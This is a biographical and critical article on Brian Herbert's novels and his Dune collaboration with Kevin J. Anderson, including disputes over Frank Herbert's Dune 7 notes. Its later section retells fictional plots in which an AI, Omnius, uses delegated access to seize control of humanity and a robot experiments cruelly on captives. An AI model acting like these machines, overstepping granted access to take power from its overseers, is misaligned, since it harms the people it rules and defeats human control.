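# Brian Herbert: novelist, co-author of the later Dune books and manager of Frank Herbert's legacy

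## Frank Herbert's son and his own novels

Brian Herbert (born 1947) is an American science fiction writer and the elder son of Frank Herbert, the author of *Dune*. He is best known for the Dune novels he has written since the late 1990s with Kevin J. Anderson, who had earlier worked on Star Wars and X-Files books. He also wrote his father's biography, heads the company that manages his father's legacy and was an executive producer of the film *Dune*, according to the author note in the bookseller Angus & Robertson's listing for *Prisoners of Arrion*. His earlier fiction is far less well known. By 1996 he had published eight novels, five of them as sole author and none in the Dune series.

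Frank Herbert (1920–1986) worked as a reporter and editor on West Coast newspapers before he became a full-time writer. SF Encyclopedia's *Herbert, Frank* lists his six Dune novels as *Dune* (1965), *Dune Messiah* (1969), *Children of Dune* (1976), *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), *Heretics of Dune* (1984) and *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985). The novels centre on Arrakis, a desert planet of giant sandworms and the only source of melange, or spice, an addictive substance that prolongs life and that a galactic empire needs. Brian Herbert compared spice to oil in a 2009 interview with the radio host Matthew Peterson (*Interview with Brian Herbert*). The empire has no computers because, some 10,000 years earlier, its people revolted against "thinking machines", the series' name for any device that does the work of a human mind, and banned them.

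*Dune* sold slowly at first. Its first printing was 2,200 copies, and Brian Herbert told Peterson that the third book was the one that reached all the bestseller lists. The sixth novel ends with its main characters cornered and a greater, unnamed enemy on the way. Frank Herbert died in February 1986 without having written the sequel, which he called "Dune 7".

### Insurance, joke books and lessons from his father

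According to BookBrowse's *Brian Herbert Biography, Books, and Similar Authors*, the family moved 23 times before Brian Herbert finished high school at 16. He married young, worked his way through the University of California, Berkeley, and graduated with a degree in sociology in 1968. He then worked in insurance for 16 years. The reference entry *Herbert, Brian 1947-* lists him as an underwriter at two large companies until 1977 and as a broker until 1984. At various times he also sold encyclopedias, waited tables, ran a gift shop in a converted London bus and shipped "golden oldies" records to the Australian outback. He didn't begin to write until he was nearly 30.

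Brian Herbert's first books, *Classic Comebacks* (1981) and *Incredible Insurance Claims* (1982), were joke books. He told the reference work *Contemporary Authors* that they grew out of humour files he kept at work "in order to maintain my sanity". He was still a broker when his first novel came out in 1983.

Frank Herbert read his son's manuscripts. In *The Story Behind Dune*, Brian Herbert recalled that his father began by saying he could not teach anyone to write, only "the care and feeding of editors", which meant making a manuscript presentable enough to escape the slush pile, the unsolicited work that editors may never read. He then taught Brian to write anyway, taking the drafts apart with him and working through how to build a world, invent characters and action, and describe it all. They had been on bad terms for much of Brian's childhood and had become close only when he was an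 adult. The essay dates from the launch of the first Dune prequel, when Brian's descent from Frank Herbert was good for sales, so his account is not disinterested. But the two did go on to write a novel together, which makes the story easy to believe.

Brian Herbert later called writing the Herbert "family business" in Critical Blast's interview *Brian Herbert*, and admitted that he had picked up one of his father's habits. When Brian was a noisy boy, Frank Herbert kept him out of the house while he worked. Brian did the same to his own three daughters only once, early on, locking them out on the lawn, where his wife found them when she came home.

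### Garbage in orbit

*Sidney's Comet* (1983) is a satire on consumption. Its future Earth has three nations, one of which follows a prophet called Uncle Rosie, who held that buying things and full employment would cure every social ill. Fantasy Literature's *Sidney's Comet by Brian Herbert* describes how this nation's government runs the economy and divides each job into tiny pieces so that everyone can have one. It discourages walking because making products that replace walking creates jobs. Manufacturers design their goods to break, and a citizen who dies of a product failure goes to the "happy shopping ground". The nation slings its rubbish into space, and centuries later the rubbish returns as a comet on course for Earth. The government denies that the comet exists while quietly working on a plan.

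Sidney Malloy has to stop it. He is an overweight clerk in a bureau that processes forms for reasons nobody knows, and he dreams of joining the Space Patrol but could never pass the physical. Herbert told *Contemporary Authors* that the book was "loosely biographical", drawn from his years in large organisations, and that it was also about handicapped people, whom society throws out like garbage. That concern is hard to see in the Fantasy Literature account, where Sidney is mostly an object of ridicule.

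A sequel, *The Garbage Chronicles* (1985), keeps the premise. Recycling is now a crime, and in the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis, an angry planet that receives the garbage decides to throw it back. Herbert's website connects the book to his father's environmental concerns.

Critics disagreed about the jokes. The Fantasy Literature review, which also ran on the blog Val's Random Comments (2013), called *Sidney's Comet* ambitious and said its economy could be read as a satire of both Reagan-era America and the Soviet Union. But it found most of the book not funny enough and said Herbert may have aimed at too many targets. Neil Gaiman, reviewing the sequel for the magazine *Imagine* in September 1985, called it one of the worst books he had read in years. Barnes & Noble's later reissue of the two novels, *The Comet Chronicles*, carries a more favorable quotation from Publishers Weekly, "unusually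 inventive and original". The quotation praises Herbert's work in general and does not name the book under review, so it is weaker evidence than the two negative reviews.

### A planetoid under a computer

*Sudanna, Sudanna* (1985) fared better. It takes place on Ut, a peanut-shaped planetoid whose vegetable-celled inhabitants live under an automated legal system. The scientist-philosophers who conquered Ut as an experiment in reshaping societies vanished long ago, but their machinery still enforces the rules. In *Sudanna, Sudanna by Brian Herbert*, the reviewer Leigh Kimmel explains that people earn their living largely by attending classes on the rules, while the authorities leave forbidden objects lying about to tempt them. Twice a year each citizen reports for a "Truthing Session", part police interrogation and part confession, in which laser blasts smooth away illegal thoughts. A computer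 named Mamacita heads the system, according to the publisher's summary in Open Road Media's *Sudanna, Sudanna*, and its firmest ban is on music. When a young man takes up a forbidden flute and skips his session, the robot police overreact so wildly that the enforcement system breaks down, though they do catch him.

Kimmel, who thought the later Dune books uninspired, loved this novel and praised Herbert for presenting its absurd world without moralising. Reviews in 1985 were also favourable. Ned Geeslin of *People* wrote that black humour set Herbert apart from his father. Herbert attributed the satire to his sociology degree.

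### *Man of Two Worlds*

Frank Herbert's part in the next book, *Man of Two Worlds* (1986), complicates that contrast. Amazing Stories' *Man of Two Worlds* dates the idea for the novel to 1983. The Dreens are aliens who create worlds by imagining them, and Earth is one of their stories. A bored young Dreen steals a spaceship and crashes into a human vessel. The ship, a self-aware machine called Patricia, destroys itself, and the injured Dreen survives by merging with a dying man, Lutt Hanson Jr. The two then fight for control of the body they share, and the fate of both planets comes to depend on them.

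Brian Herbert told Peterson that he meant it as a serious novel and spent about 13 months on the first draft. His father then found the time to work on it intensely for six or seven months. "People think that the humor in there is mine," he said, "but it's mostly Dad's." Nobody else has described how they divided the work, but a reason to trust his account is that he gives credit to his father rather than himself.

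The novel appeared in May 1986, three months after Frank Herbert's death. Kirkus Reviews (1986) found "great charm and freshness" but also a wobbly plot and many loose ends. Ben Bova, in the *Los Angeles Times*, liked how the invented humans begin to shape their inventors. SF Encyclopedia classes it as minor. Brian Herbert has called it both the last book his father wrote and his father's last published work. The second description is not quite right, since SF Encyclopedia also lists *The Ascension Factor*, a collaboration with Bill Ransom published in 1988.

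### Abduction, religion and a Nebula nomination

In *Prisoners of Arionn* (1987), aliens uproot the San Francisco Bay Area, enclose it and carry it towards a distant planet. Herbert focuses mostly on one family inside: a psychotic mother who forgets her medicine, a father with three jobs, a domineering grandmother who becomes acting mayor, and an eleven-year-old girl trying to hold the household together. Gerald Jonas in the *New York Times* called it a "novel of character". Tom Easton in *Analog* saw faults in it but thought it much better than *Sudanna, Sudanna* because Herbert had more control over his material. According to *Herbert, Brian 1947-*, other reviewers complained of a patchy plot and underdeveloped ideas but still recommended the book.

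Herbert wrote *The Race for God* (1990) out of anger. He told *Contemporary Authors* that the long history of religious conflict had left him disappointed in human nature, and that the book's message was "Respect the beliefs of other people." He also called this an ecological message because, he said, war is a terrible polluter.

*The Race for God* is the novel behind the Nebula nomination that Brian Herbert's biographies mention, usually without a title. The Nebula is the annual prize of the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA), and *Contemporary Authors* records a nomination for best novel in 1990. Yet *The Race for God* is not among the six finalists for best novel listed in SFWA's *1990 Nebula Awards*. That alone does not rule out a nomination, because the rules then let a book compete in the year after it came out. But Science Fiction Awards Database's *Brian Herbert* lists no Nebula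 nomination for him in any year. BookBrowse calls the novel a "preliminary" nominee. Under the old procedure, which the reference article *Nebula Award for Best Novel* describes, a book with ten or more nominations went on a preliminary list, and the members then voted to decide the final ballot. *The Race for God* evidently got only as far as the preliminary list, so the credit now in circulation, "Nominated for the Nebula Award", overstates its result.

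### The later novels

Brian Herbert published two novels with Marie Landis, *Memorymakers* (1991) and *Blood on the Sun* (1996), before Dune took over most of his time. He returned to fiction of his own with the Timeweb trilogy (2006–2008). He told Critical Blast that its premise is an ecological disaster in which several worlds in a galaxy form a single ecosystem that is disintegrating. The hero, Noah Watanabe, is a "galactic ecologist" who leads a band of eco-warriors in repairing planets that an empire of merchant princes has stripped. The starships are living creatures. Publishers Weekly judged the first volume a shaky start. Cynthia Ward, reviewing the second for SciFi.com, admired the plotting but found the prose stiff, and wrote that nothing in the book would have surprised a science fiction reader of 1965.

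He then wrote the Hellhole trilogy (2011–2014) with Anderson, their one series outside Dune. Kirkus Reviews' *HELLHOLE* describes a decadent aristocracy that exploits its outer worlds, and a general who loses a rebellion against it because he will not fight as dirtily as his enemies. The rulers exile him to a planet that an asteroid wrecked centuries earlier. Colonists there who fall into pools of strange water come out with alien minds alongside their own, a device similar to the shared body in *Man of Two Worlds*. Kirkus Reviews (2010) found the book dull and wrote that "nothing here has any real heft."

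Herbert rates two other late books among his best. In *Ocean* (2013), which he wrote with his wife, Jan, sea creatures tired of pollution declare war on the United States as the worst polluter. *The Little Green Book of Chairman Rahma* (2014) imagines a green utopia that has become a police state, which confines people to crowded reservations and recycles those who break the environmental rules. His website, *Brian Herbert, Novelist*, also lists *The Assassination of Billy Jeeling* (2018), about an old inventor whose flying city has been cleaning the atmosphere for decades and whose secrets a world government wants, and *The Unborn* (2019), in which a man wakes in 2097 with no memory, beside his murdered lover. Anderson (2011) announced in *THE GARBAGE CHRONICLES Available Again* that his own press had taken on two previously unpublished Herbert novels, *The Stolen Gospels* and *The Lost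 Apostles*.

In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018), a reader asked Herbert what message his father had meant the Dune series to convey. He gave three: do not trust political leaders, care for the environment, and beware of thinking machines. His own plots reflect the first two fairly well, though unevenly. Ecology is central to the garbage novels, recedes for about twenty years, then returns with Timeweb and dominates nearly everything he has written without Anderson since. Bad government appears more consistently, from the officials who deny the comet to the aristocrats of Hellhole. *Prisoners of Arionn* and *The Unborn* fit neither pattern. When the two concerns conflict, as in *Chairman Rahma*, the state is the villain even when its cause is the environment.

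Thinking machines are much scarcer. Patricia is gone almost as soon as *Man of Two Worlds* begins. The exception is Mamacita, a computer with dictatorial power over a people. Herbert invented it 17 years before he and Anderson published their first novel about the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt behind Dune's ban on such machines. The tyranny on Ut is comic, though, consisting of classes, inspections and fines of conscience, and a young man with a flute brings it down.

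## How Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson write Dune novels

For about eleven years after his father's death, Brian Herbert turned down every suggestion that he continue the Dune series or let somebody else do it. He told Peterson in 2009 that his main reason was his mother. Beverly Herbert had listened to her husband's drafts and told him what to cut. She thought of the title *Chapterhouse: Dune* and died in 1984, while Frank was still writing it. The book closes with Frank's three-page tribute to her. Brian regarded his parents as a writing team and thought the series should end there, even though the story stopped on a cliffhanger.

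Brian Herbert had practical reasons too. Well-known writers offered to collaborate, but he had not felt the energy such a project needed, he told Linda Richards of January Magazine in January 2000. He also had nothing to work from. Frank Herbert had been highlighting the fifth and sixth novels in yellow shortly before he died, but nobody could find those copies afterwards.

His resistance may have been weaker than this suggests. In an account for the official Dune website, Herbert wrote that work on his father's biography had made him want to write a novel about the Butlerian Jihad, and that other writers approached him because they had heard of his interest. In 2018 he told the Science Fiction Book Club that it had been "inevitable" that he would write Dune novels.

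### From an anthology to a $3 million trilogy

In 1996 Ed Kramer, an editor and convention sponsor, talked Herbert into co-editing an anthology of Dune stories by well-known authors. Kevin J. Anderson, one of those invited, replied that he would love to write a story and, in what he called a "shot in the dark", asked about a novel, preferably a sequel to *Chapterhouse: Dune*. The letter reached Herbert in January 1997. He left it unanswered for about a month, partly, he told Richards, because he was afraid they would hit it off and he would have to write the book. He read all the Anderson he could find, then telephoned him, and they got along well.

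Anderson hoped to write Dune 7, and Herbert hoped to go back 10,000 years to the Butlerian Jihad. Herbert told Neuman (2009), in *Winds of Dune Author Brian Herbert on Flipping the Myth of Jihad*, that they settled instead on a story about the core characters of *Dune*, beginning 30 or 40 years before the original.

In early May 1997 Herbert met Anderson and his wife, the novelist Rebecca Moesta, and the three of them plotted quickly, writing ideas down or talking into a tape recorder. Two weeks later, by Herbert's account, an estate lawyer called to say that two of Frank Herbert's safe deposit boxes, which the family had not known about, had turned up in a suburb of Seattle. They contained papers and old floppy disks, including notes for Dune 7. Herbert then searched his own house and found a much larger pile of working notes. He believed his mother had psychic gifts and took the timing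 as a message from her that this was the right team, which overcame his original objection.

Brian Herbert spent part of the summer in Europe on an anniversary trip, with a laptop and a small printer, exchanging FedEx packages with Anderson. By the end of it they had a 141-page proposal for a trilogy. In November, Quinn (1997) reported in *Bantam Pays $3M for 'Dune' Prequels by Herbert's Son* that Bantam had won the North American rights for about $1 million a book. According to an announcement of the deal, *The Prelude to Dune Trilogy*, the original publisher, Putnam, offered seven figures, Simon & Schuster topped that, and Bantam outbid them both. Bantam had just dropped out of an expensive auction for books tied to the new Star Wars films, so it had money to spend and needed other books to fill the gap.

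Kramer's anthology was never published. When Critical Blast asked in 2009 about a book of Dune stories by other writers, Herbert said that checking their facts would be so much work that he and Anderson might as well write the stories themselves.

### Dividing the work

Herbert compiled an index, which he calls the Dune Concordance, of the people, places and details in his father's six novels so that he could check his own facts. He said his father had never wanted to open a reader's letter that began "Dear Jerk". The index took about a year to compile and runs to 600 single-spaced pages, of which 50 or 60 cover the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood that secretly influences the empire's rulers. Herbert told Richards that he could use it to find the page that describes Duke Leto's eyes.

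Herbert often says that he made the concordance before writing a word in the series. That can be true only of the novels, not the proposal, because by his own account the concordance was little more than half finished when the proposal was ready. He has never published it, though he told Critical Blast that he and Anderson had thought about doing so but would need to add all the newer books.

Herbert lives on an island near Seattle and Anderson lives near Denver. They meet once or twice a year to plot the novels, and they keep going until, as Anderson told Richards, each has the identical book in his head. Anderson's *Brainstorming THE SISTERHOOD OF DUNE* (2010) describes a session that took most of a week, and his *Brainstorming MENTATS OF DUNE* (2012) calls the trip to see Herbert "an annual pilgrimage".

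They then split the book by storyline. At a 2006 bookshop event, transcribed in Adventures in SciFi Publishing's *An Interview with Kevin J. Anderson and Brian Herbert*, Herbert said they each write about fifty chapters. In 2018 he said that Anderson, who has a physics degree, tends to take the more scientific storylines, while he takes the more philosophical ones, such as those about the Bene Gesserit. At the 2006 event, however, Anderson described his own share as "flat-out action stuff", mainly space battles, and said Herbert handled the philosophy and the ecology.

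After the first draft, Herbert and Anderson each rewrite the other's chapters. They change the text directly on the computer, so neither can see who cut which word, and Anderson thinks this prevents quarrels. He estimates that *House Atreides* went through 10 or 11 drafts, and by 2006 he was talking of 12 or 13 exchanges per book. Each keeps the manuscript for about a month while the other does his own work. The cover can also affect the text, because their artist paints it from an outline before the novel is finished and they then describe what he painted.

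This is very different from how Brian Herbert wrote *Man of Two Worlds*, which he drafted alone before his father revised it. Herbert and Anderson also work at different speeds. Anderson told Richards that he had written nine books in the previous year and 14 the year before that. Herbert said in 2006 that he had needed the two years their contract allowed for each book, and that he was the one who had asked to be excused from a publicity tour to finish on time.

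### What Frank Herbert left behind

Quinn's report of the Bantam deal described the prequels as "based on notes and outlines Frank Herbert left at his death". Fans have argued about those notes ever since, and some have doubted that they exist. In 2010 a forum member called D Pope gathered ten years of statements about them in the thread *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*. The forum is hostile to Herbert and Anderson, but its quotations from January Magazine and Neuman match the original interviews.

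Accounts differ most on the size of the Dune 7 outline. In 1999 Anderson called it "full and complete". In an interview for the 2006 audiobook of *Hunters of Dune*, which a fan transcribed, Herbert said it was three pages, or maybe two and a half, and offered "clues" more than a roadmap. He told Neuman in 2009 that it was a 30-page outline, and in 2018 he spoke of about 30 pages of notes. He told Critical Blast that there were thirty pages of notes with an outline in them, which probably reconciles these figures. If so, the outline itself was short, and "full and complete" gave readers the wrong idea of how much of the plot Frank Herbert had worked out.

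The other notes have no settled page count either. Brian Herbert put them at 1,300 pages in 1999 and 2000, at 1,500 in a Publishers Weekly interview in February 2003, and at more than 1,000 in 2009 and 2018. Anderson has usually put them at 3,000 or more. Between them, they have said the notes were found in an attic, a storage loft and the rafters of a garage. These differences don't prove that they invented anything. Perhaps nobody counted the pages, and a loft above a garage would fit all three descriptions. But the totals don't show how much of the new novels comes from Frank Herbert, especially since Anderson said the papers included character sketches and chapter epigraphs, many of which Frank Herbert had presumably already used.

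The order of events is also uncertain. Herbert told Richards that he and Anderson had "an incredible proposal" before the boxes appeared, and in a 2004 interview with a Russian fan site the two said they had already sent it to publishers. In Herbert's longer account, they wrote the proposal after the find. An old text from the official website, which survives as a quotation on the reader's page *Frank Herbert's seventh Dune novel*, dates the discovery to 1996, before Anderson's letter arrived. The longer account is the most convincing because it gives a detailed sequence of events and fits a sale in November 1997. Even in that account, they had chosen a prequel and begun plotting it before they read any of the Dune 7 notes.

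Anderson answered the doubters in December 2005 in the official *DUNE 7 BLOG* (2005). He wrote that their editors and publisher had read the outline, and that Frank Herbert's own editor had read it when Herbert first sold the book. He also posted pictures of disks labeled "Dune 7 Outline" and "Dune 7 Notes" in Frank Herbert's handwriting. He suggested that anyone still unconvinced was probably also tracking Elvis sightings. Byron Merritt, Frank Herbert's grandson, had said a year earlier that he too had seen the papers.

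These witnesses all had a stake in the books, and a picture of a label cannot show what is on the disk. The point about the editor is also odd, since Brian Herbert wrote that his father had sold Dune 7 to Berkley Books but that nobody knew of any outline. Perhaps the family never asked. Still, the outline probably exists, because a writer with a contract for a seventh novel would very likely have left something, and a hoax would have needed the help of relatives and publishers. In *The SandRider interviews Norman Spinrad about Frank Herbert & DUNE, January 2009*, SandRider (2009) asked the novelist Norman Spinrad about Dune 7 and whether the pair had used the notes faithfully, and he gave a less committal answer that began "Maybe".

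It is less clear how closely the two sequels follow the outline. The best evidence is Herbert's own answer at the 2006 bookshop event, where someone asked whether the resolution was his and Anderson's or his father's. After a long pause he called it "a combination", saying that Frank Herbert had laid out a structure and that he and Anderson had created new characters and storylines to fit it. Anderson also overstated the family's mandate, writing on the blog that Frank Herbert had asked Brian to write more Dune novels with him, particularly about the Butlerian Jihad. Brian recalled only a general conversation about collaborating, with no details or direction.

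Brian Herbert and Anderson have not published the outline. In 2004 they said that doing so would give away the story, but that reason no longer applied after *Sandworms of Dune* came out in 2007. *The Road to Dune* (2005) printed other papers by Frank Herbert, including letters and unused chapters. According to Hachette's *The Road to Dune* (2012), it also contains *Spice Planet*, a novella that Brian Herbert and Anderson wrote from one of Frank Herbert's detailed outlines.

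A reader who signs himself Gunnar checked some of this at California State University, Fullerton, which holds a large collection of Frank Herbert's manuscripts. In four hours he got through three of the eight boxes on *Dune*. Gunnar (2012), in *The Herbert Papers*, reported that nearly all of Frank Herbert's writing in *The Road to Dune* came from that library. He did not find the *Spice Planet* outline, but he found a similar one with later character names and was satisfied that the other existed. His findings support Brian Herbert and Anderson's account, and he had no commercial interest in it. However, they concern the first novel, and he saw nothing about the seventh.

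### Seventeen novels

Herbert and Anderson have published 17 Dune novels together, nearly three times as many as Frank Herbert wrote.

| Group | Novels | Place in the fictional chronology |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude to Dune | *House Atreides* (1999), *House Harkonnen* (2000), *House Corrino* (2001) | The decades before *Dune* |
| Legends of Dune | *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), *The Machine Crusade* (2003), *The Battle of Corrin* (2004) | About 10,000 years before *Dune* |
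| Dune 7 | *Hunters of Dune* (2006), *Sandworms of Dune* (2007) | After *Chapterhouse: Dune* |
| Heroes of Dune | *Paul of Dune* (2008), *The Winds of Dune* (2009), *Princess of Dune* (2023) | Around the events of *Dune* and *Dune Messiah* |
| Great Schools of Dune | *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), *Mentats of Dune* (2014), *Navigators of Dune* (2016) | About a century after the Butlerian Jihad |
| Caladan | *The Duke of Caladan* (2020), *The Lady of Caladan* (2021) and *The Heir of Caladan* (2022) | Shortly before *Dune* |

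The order of the books has puzzled readers waiting for the end of the story. The blog The Wertzone (2009) called it strange that the pair had not started with Dune 7 and doubted that the book needed so much setup. Anderson said in 2000 that nobody writes a grand finale and then adds a few more books. Herbert told Critical Blast that they had always planned to carry characters from the Butlerian Jihad novels into the conclusion. In a 2007 online chat, the two said that the prequels were also meant to revive interest in the series.

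In 2009, with ten novels out, Herbert told Critical Blast that two more were under contract and that three might follow about the founding of the schools that train the empire's specialists. Anything beyond those 15 felt like "too many books", he said. He and Anderson published the three school novels, with *Navigators of Dune* replacing a planned book about swordmasters. But they put off the two contracted novels, *The Throne of Dune* and *Leto of Dune*, and still have not published them. The Caladan trilogy and *Princess of Dune* brought the total to 17, two more than his limit.

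He had said only that there "might" be three more, so this was a change of mind rather than a broken promise. By 2018 he was saying there would probably be others. No new novel has followed *Princess of Dune*, which the author note in BOOM! Studios' *DUNE* lists as their latest. Their newest Dune book is the first half of a graphic novel adaptation of *Dune Messiah*. *Abrams ComicArts to Publish Dune Messiah Graphic Novel* (Shabbir, 2026) gives its release date as November 3, 2026.

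### Sales and reviews

*House Atreides* entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number 13 in October 1999 and rose to 12. Anderson wrote on the Dune 7 blog that it sold three times what the publisher had expected. The next two prequels both reached number 8. *Publishers Weekly* reported in October 2001 that Bantam had 130,000 copies of *House Corrino* in print. *The Butlerian Jihad* and *The Machine Crusade* reached number 7. Later prequels did less well, with *The Winds of Dune* reaching 15, *Sisterhood of Dune* entering at 23 and *Mentats of Dune* entering at 17.

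Herbert also credits the prequels with helping his father's books. He told Publishers Weekly in 2003 that sales of *Dune* had "almost quadrupled" since he and Anderson began writing, but he gave no figures. The original publisher's reissue of Frank Herbert's novels, timed to coincide with *House Atreides*, and a later television miniseries of *Dune* may also have raised sales. The prequels plausibly helped, since Anderson brought readers from his Star Wars books, but nobody has shown that they quadrupled sales.

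Publishers Weekly called *House Corrino* "a fully satisfying conclusion" to its trilogy and, ten years later, called *Sisterhood of Dune* "shallow but fun". John Snider of the website SciFi Dimensions found the first three prequels "pulpy" but granted that they made Frank Herbert's ideas more accessible. Jon Michaud wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2013 that turning *Dune* into a franchise had done much to obscure the power of the original novel.

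Most of the critics think the new books are simpler than the old ones, and Herbert and Anderson partly agree. Herbert told Richards that they had deliberately moved away from the long conversations of the fifth and sixth novels and put in more action, as in *Dune*, with the messages underneath. He told Publishers Weekly that his father's most important lesson was that a writer is an entertainer first and will put readers to sleep by preaching. This is a fair defence of the pace, but it does not answer the charge of shallowness, because *Dune* had both action and depth. Anderson said the most common complaint he heard was that *House Atreides* was not as good as *Dune*, and that he could live with that.

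Anderson wrote in 2005 that opponents had posted 60 one-star reviews of *House Atreides* on Amazon before even review copies went out, and that several later apologised. He called the remaining critics the "Talifan" and told anyone who saw the novels as a cash cow not to buy them. In a gentler letter on the same page, Herbert pointed out that he could have made more money by starting straight after his father's death, and asked for "a fair shake". He did not claim to have anywhere near his father's talent, but wrote that as a boy he had enjoyed Ruth Plumly Thompson's continuations of the Oz series as much as L. Frank Baum's originals.

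## The war against thinking machines and what Brian Herbert has said about AI

Frank Herbert wrote very little about the Butlerian Jihad. In *Dune*, a Bene Gesserit elder tells Paul Atreides that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. Leanpub (2026), an online publisher announcing a book about Dune and the power structure around AI, remarked that almost nobody finishes that sentence, which ends with people enslaved by other people. The novel's glossary describes the revolt as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". The revolt's chief commandment remains in the empire's scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

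Frank Herbert returned to the subject in *God Emperor of Dune*, where the emperor Leto II says that the rebels were attacking a machine attitude as much as the machines. But he wrote mostly about what came afterwards, when the empire trains people called Mentats to do the work of computers and advise its rulers. Irtenkauf (2025), in *Das Computer-Dilemma*, reads the Mentats as a reflection on how to deal with artificial intelligence. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* suggests a more practical motive, that the Jihad let Herbert skip the AI of the distant future and concentrate on power, gender and the structure of society. Both readings may be right. He wrote almost nothing about the war's causes, leaders and battles, so Brian Herbert and Anderson had to invent most of them.

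### How the machines take over

Their version is the Legends of Dune trilogy (2002–2004). In its backstory, the people of an old interstellar empire have grown complacent because machines do so much for them. Twenty rebels who call themselves the Titans exploit this dependence and conquer them. So far the story stays close to Frank Herbert's sentence, because a few people with machines rule everyone else.

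To hold on to power, the Titans have their brains moved into canisters that fit into a variety of mechanical bodies. They become cymeks, who can live for centuries and are very hard to kill. Their conquest had already put power in a few hands, and now their subjects can't count on old age to end their rule.

The Titans find governing so many planets tedious, and one of them, Xerxes, leaves more and more of it to an artificial intelligence they designed. Another Titan, Barbarossa, had earlier programmed their machines with a human appetite for conquest. The network uses the access Xerxes gave it to seize control and becomes Omnius, a computer mind with copies on every planet it rules. The Titans become its servants. They have repeated the mistake of the complacent empire they conquered, though that empire lost its freedom to other humans rather than to a machine with aims of its own.

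Omnius rules for about a thousand years. It aims to replace human disorder with machine order, and it leaves the study of humans to Erasmus, an independent robot who wants to understand them completely so that thinking machines can surpass them. He keeps people in slave pens, tortures them and cuts them open alive. He acts out of curiosity, not hatred, and feels no obligation to the people he experiments on.

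One of Erasmus's captives is Serena Butler, the daughter of a leader of the League of Nobles, the alliance of planets that are still free. She gives birth to a son, Manion. Erasmus finds the child a distraction, so he removes Serena's uterus and kills the boy in front of her. The murder sets off a slave revolt on Earth that Iblis Ginjo, a human overseer, has been organising. Vorian Atreides, the son of the Titan Agamemnon and until then a loyal servant of the machines, changes sides when he learns of the killing. He and Ginjo escape with Serena, and the League soon destroys Earth with nuclear weapons to get rid of the Omnius there.

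### A victory that kills billions

The free humans are morally flawed. On the League planet Poritrin, nobles keep slaves, make them work on the war effort and crush their revolts. Ginjo becomes the religious head of the Jihad and uses it for his own gain, while a secret organ-harvesting operation runs under his leadership. When people tire of fighting, Serena travels to the machine capital, Corrin, on the pretext of negotiating, but plans to provoke Omnius into killing her so that her martyrdom will keep the war going.

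In *The Battle of Corrin*, a century after the revolt began, Omnius releases an engineered virus that kills 43 percent of the people it infects. The humans respond by attacking every machine planet at once with nuclear weapons, using ships that jump instantly across space but fail to arrive about one time in ten. The attacks destroy Omnius everywhere but Corrin, and also kill billions of human captives.

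After a standoff of almost 20 years, the human fleet moves against Corrin and finds two million hostages in orbit, in containers rigged to explode if it advances. Vorian is ready to sacrifice them, but his protégé Abulurd refuses and disables the fleet's weapons, and many more soldiers die as a result. Neither man knows that the robot Erasmus has already switched off the explosives, which dooms the machine empire. Erasmus did it to save Gilbertus Albans, who has slipped aboard one of the containers. Years earlier, Erasmus had bet Omnius that he could raise a human child to be as orderly as a machine, and he came to love Gilbertus, the child he raised.

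The ban comes from Rayna Butler, Serena's great-grandniece, who survived the virus as a child but lost her parents to it. She says Serena appeared to her in a vision, though illness may have caused it. Her followers smash anything that resembles a thinking machine, including medical equipment that patients need, but still travel by spaceship. Herbert and Anderson attribute the famous commandment to this traumatised girl, backed by a mob, whereas in *Dune* it sounds like the settled wisdom of an old civilisation.

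### The anti-machine movement

The Great Schools trilogy (2012–2016) begins about eighty years later, when that mob has become a political power. Its leader, Manford Torondo, is a demagogue who lost both legs to a bomb. He has millions of followers, exploits their religious fears and frightens even the emperor. The emperor's niece dies in one of his riots. When Gilbertus Albans, who now runs a school for Mentats, refuses to make his students swear an oath to the movement, Torondo's forces invade the school and execute him.

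Torondo has some of his facts right. Gilbertus is hiding a copy of Erasmus, and the Sisterhood, the future Bene Gesserit, secretly keeps computers to manage its breeding records. Torondo's main opponent, Josef Venport, is not an attractive alternative either. Venport is a shipping magnate with a near-monopoly on space travel who pays scientists to restore old cymek technology and has the emperor assassinated for seizing his spice business. Little in the series suggests that it endorses either the zealot or the industrialist.

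In The Verge's *The authors of Navigators of Dune on building an epic, lasting world* (2016), Anderson described the trilogy as dealing with "the vicious war between reason and fanaticism," a conflict he said the world was facing at the time. In the same article, Brian Herbert talked about his father's notes and the future of the series. The plot alone doesn't show that Herbert would have described the trilogy as Anderson did.

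### An ending with machines in it

Herbert and Anderson had already written the end of the story by then. *Chapterhouse: Dune* closes with a mysterious old couple, Daniel and Marty, watching the heroes escape. *Sandworms of Dune* (2007) reveals that they are Omnius and Erasmus, who have returned to finish the war. They were rebuilt thousands of years after Corrin because Omnius sent out a radio message before it was destroyed.

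Humanity's defenders again depend on machines, ordering weapons and navigation devices from Ix, a planet known for its technology, without realising that shape-changers called Face Dancers control it. At the critical moment all the equipment fails. A superhuman navigator, Norma Cenva, then arrives with a fleet, wrecks the machine forces and carries Omnius off into another dimension. Publishers Weekly complained that the climax needed at least four such rescues.

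Erasmus, who turns out to have been the real planner, lets Duncan Idaho choose whether to destroy one side or let both recover. Duncan, a warrior who has died and returned in cloned bodies many times since *Dune*, chooses peace. He merges his mind with the robot's, which gives him the codes that run the machine worlds. Erasmus, still trying to learn what it is to be human, asks Duncan to help him die. Duncan sends some of the surviving machines to the planet Qelso to help its people hold back a spreading desert, and he plans for humans and machines to live together everywhere.

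So humans and machines do coexist, but the peace depends on Duncan, who is part human and part machine and personally controls an entire civilisation. Frank Herbert spent much of his series warning readers about heroes with that kind of power. *Sandworms of Dune* presents Duncan's power as a happy ending, and no character asks what would happen if he were wrong.

These plots make a stronger case against handing over control than for banning thinking machines. Nearly every disaster in the books begins when somebody gives away a job they should have kept, or at least watched. Omnius is a reason to fear thinking machines, and the humans who fight it are right to do so. But fanatics soon take over the ban, the most thoughtful institutions evade it, and Duncan finally abandons the idea behind it.

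### Did a robot war replace Frank Herbert's warning?

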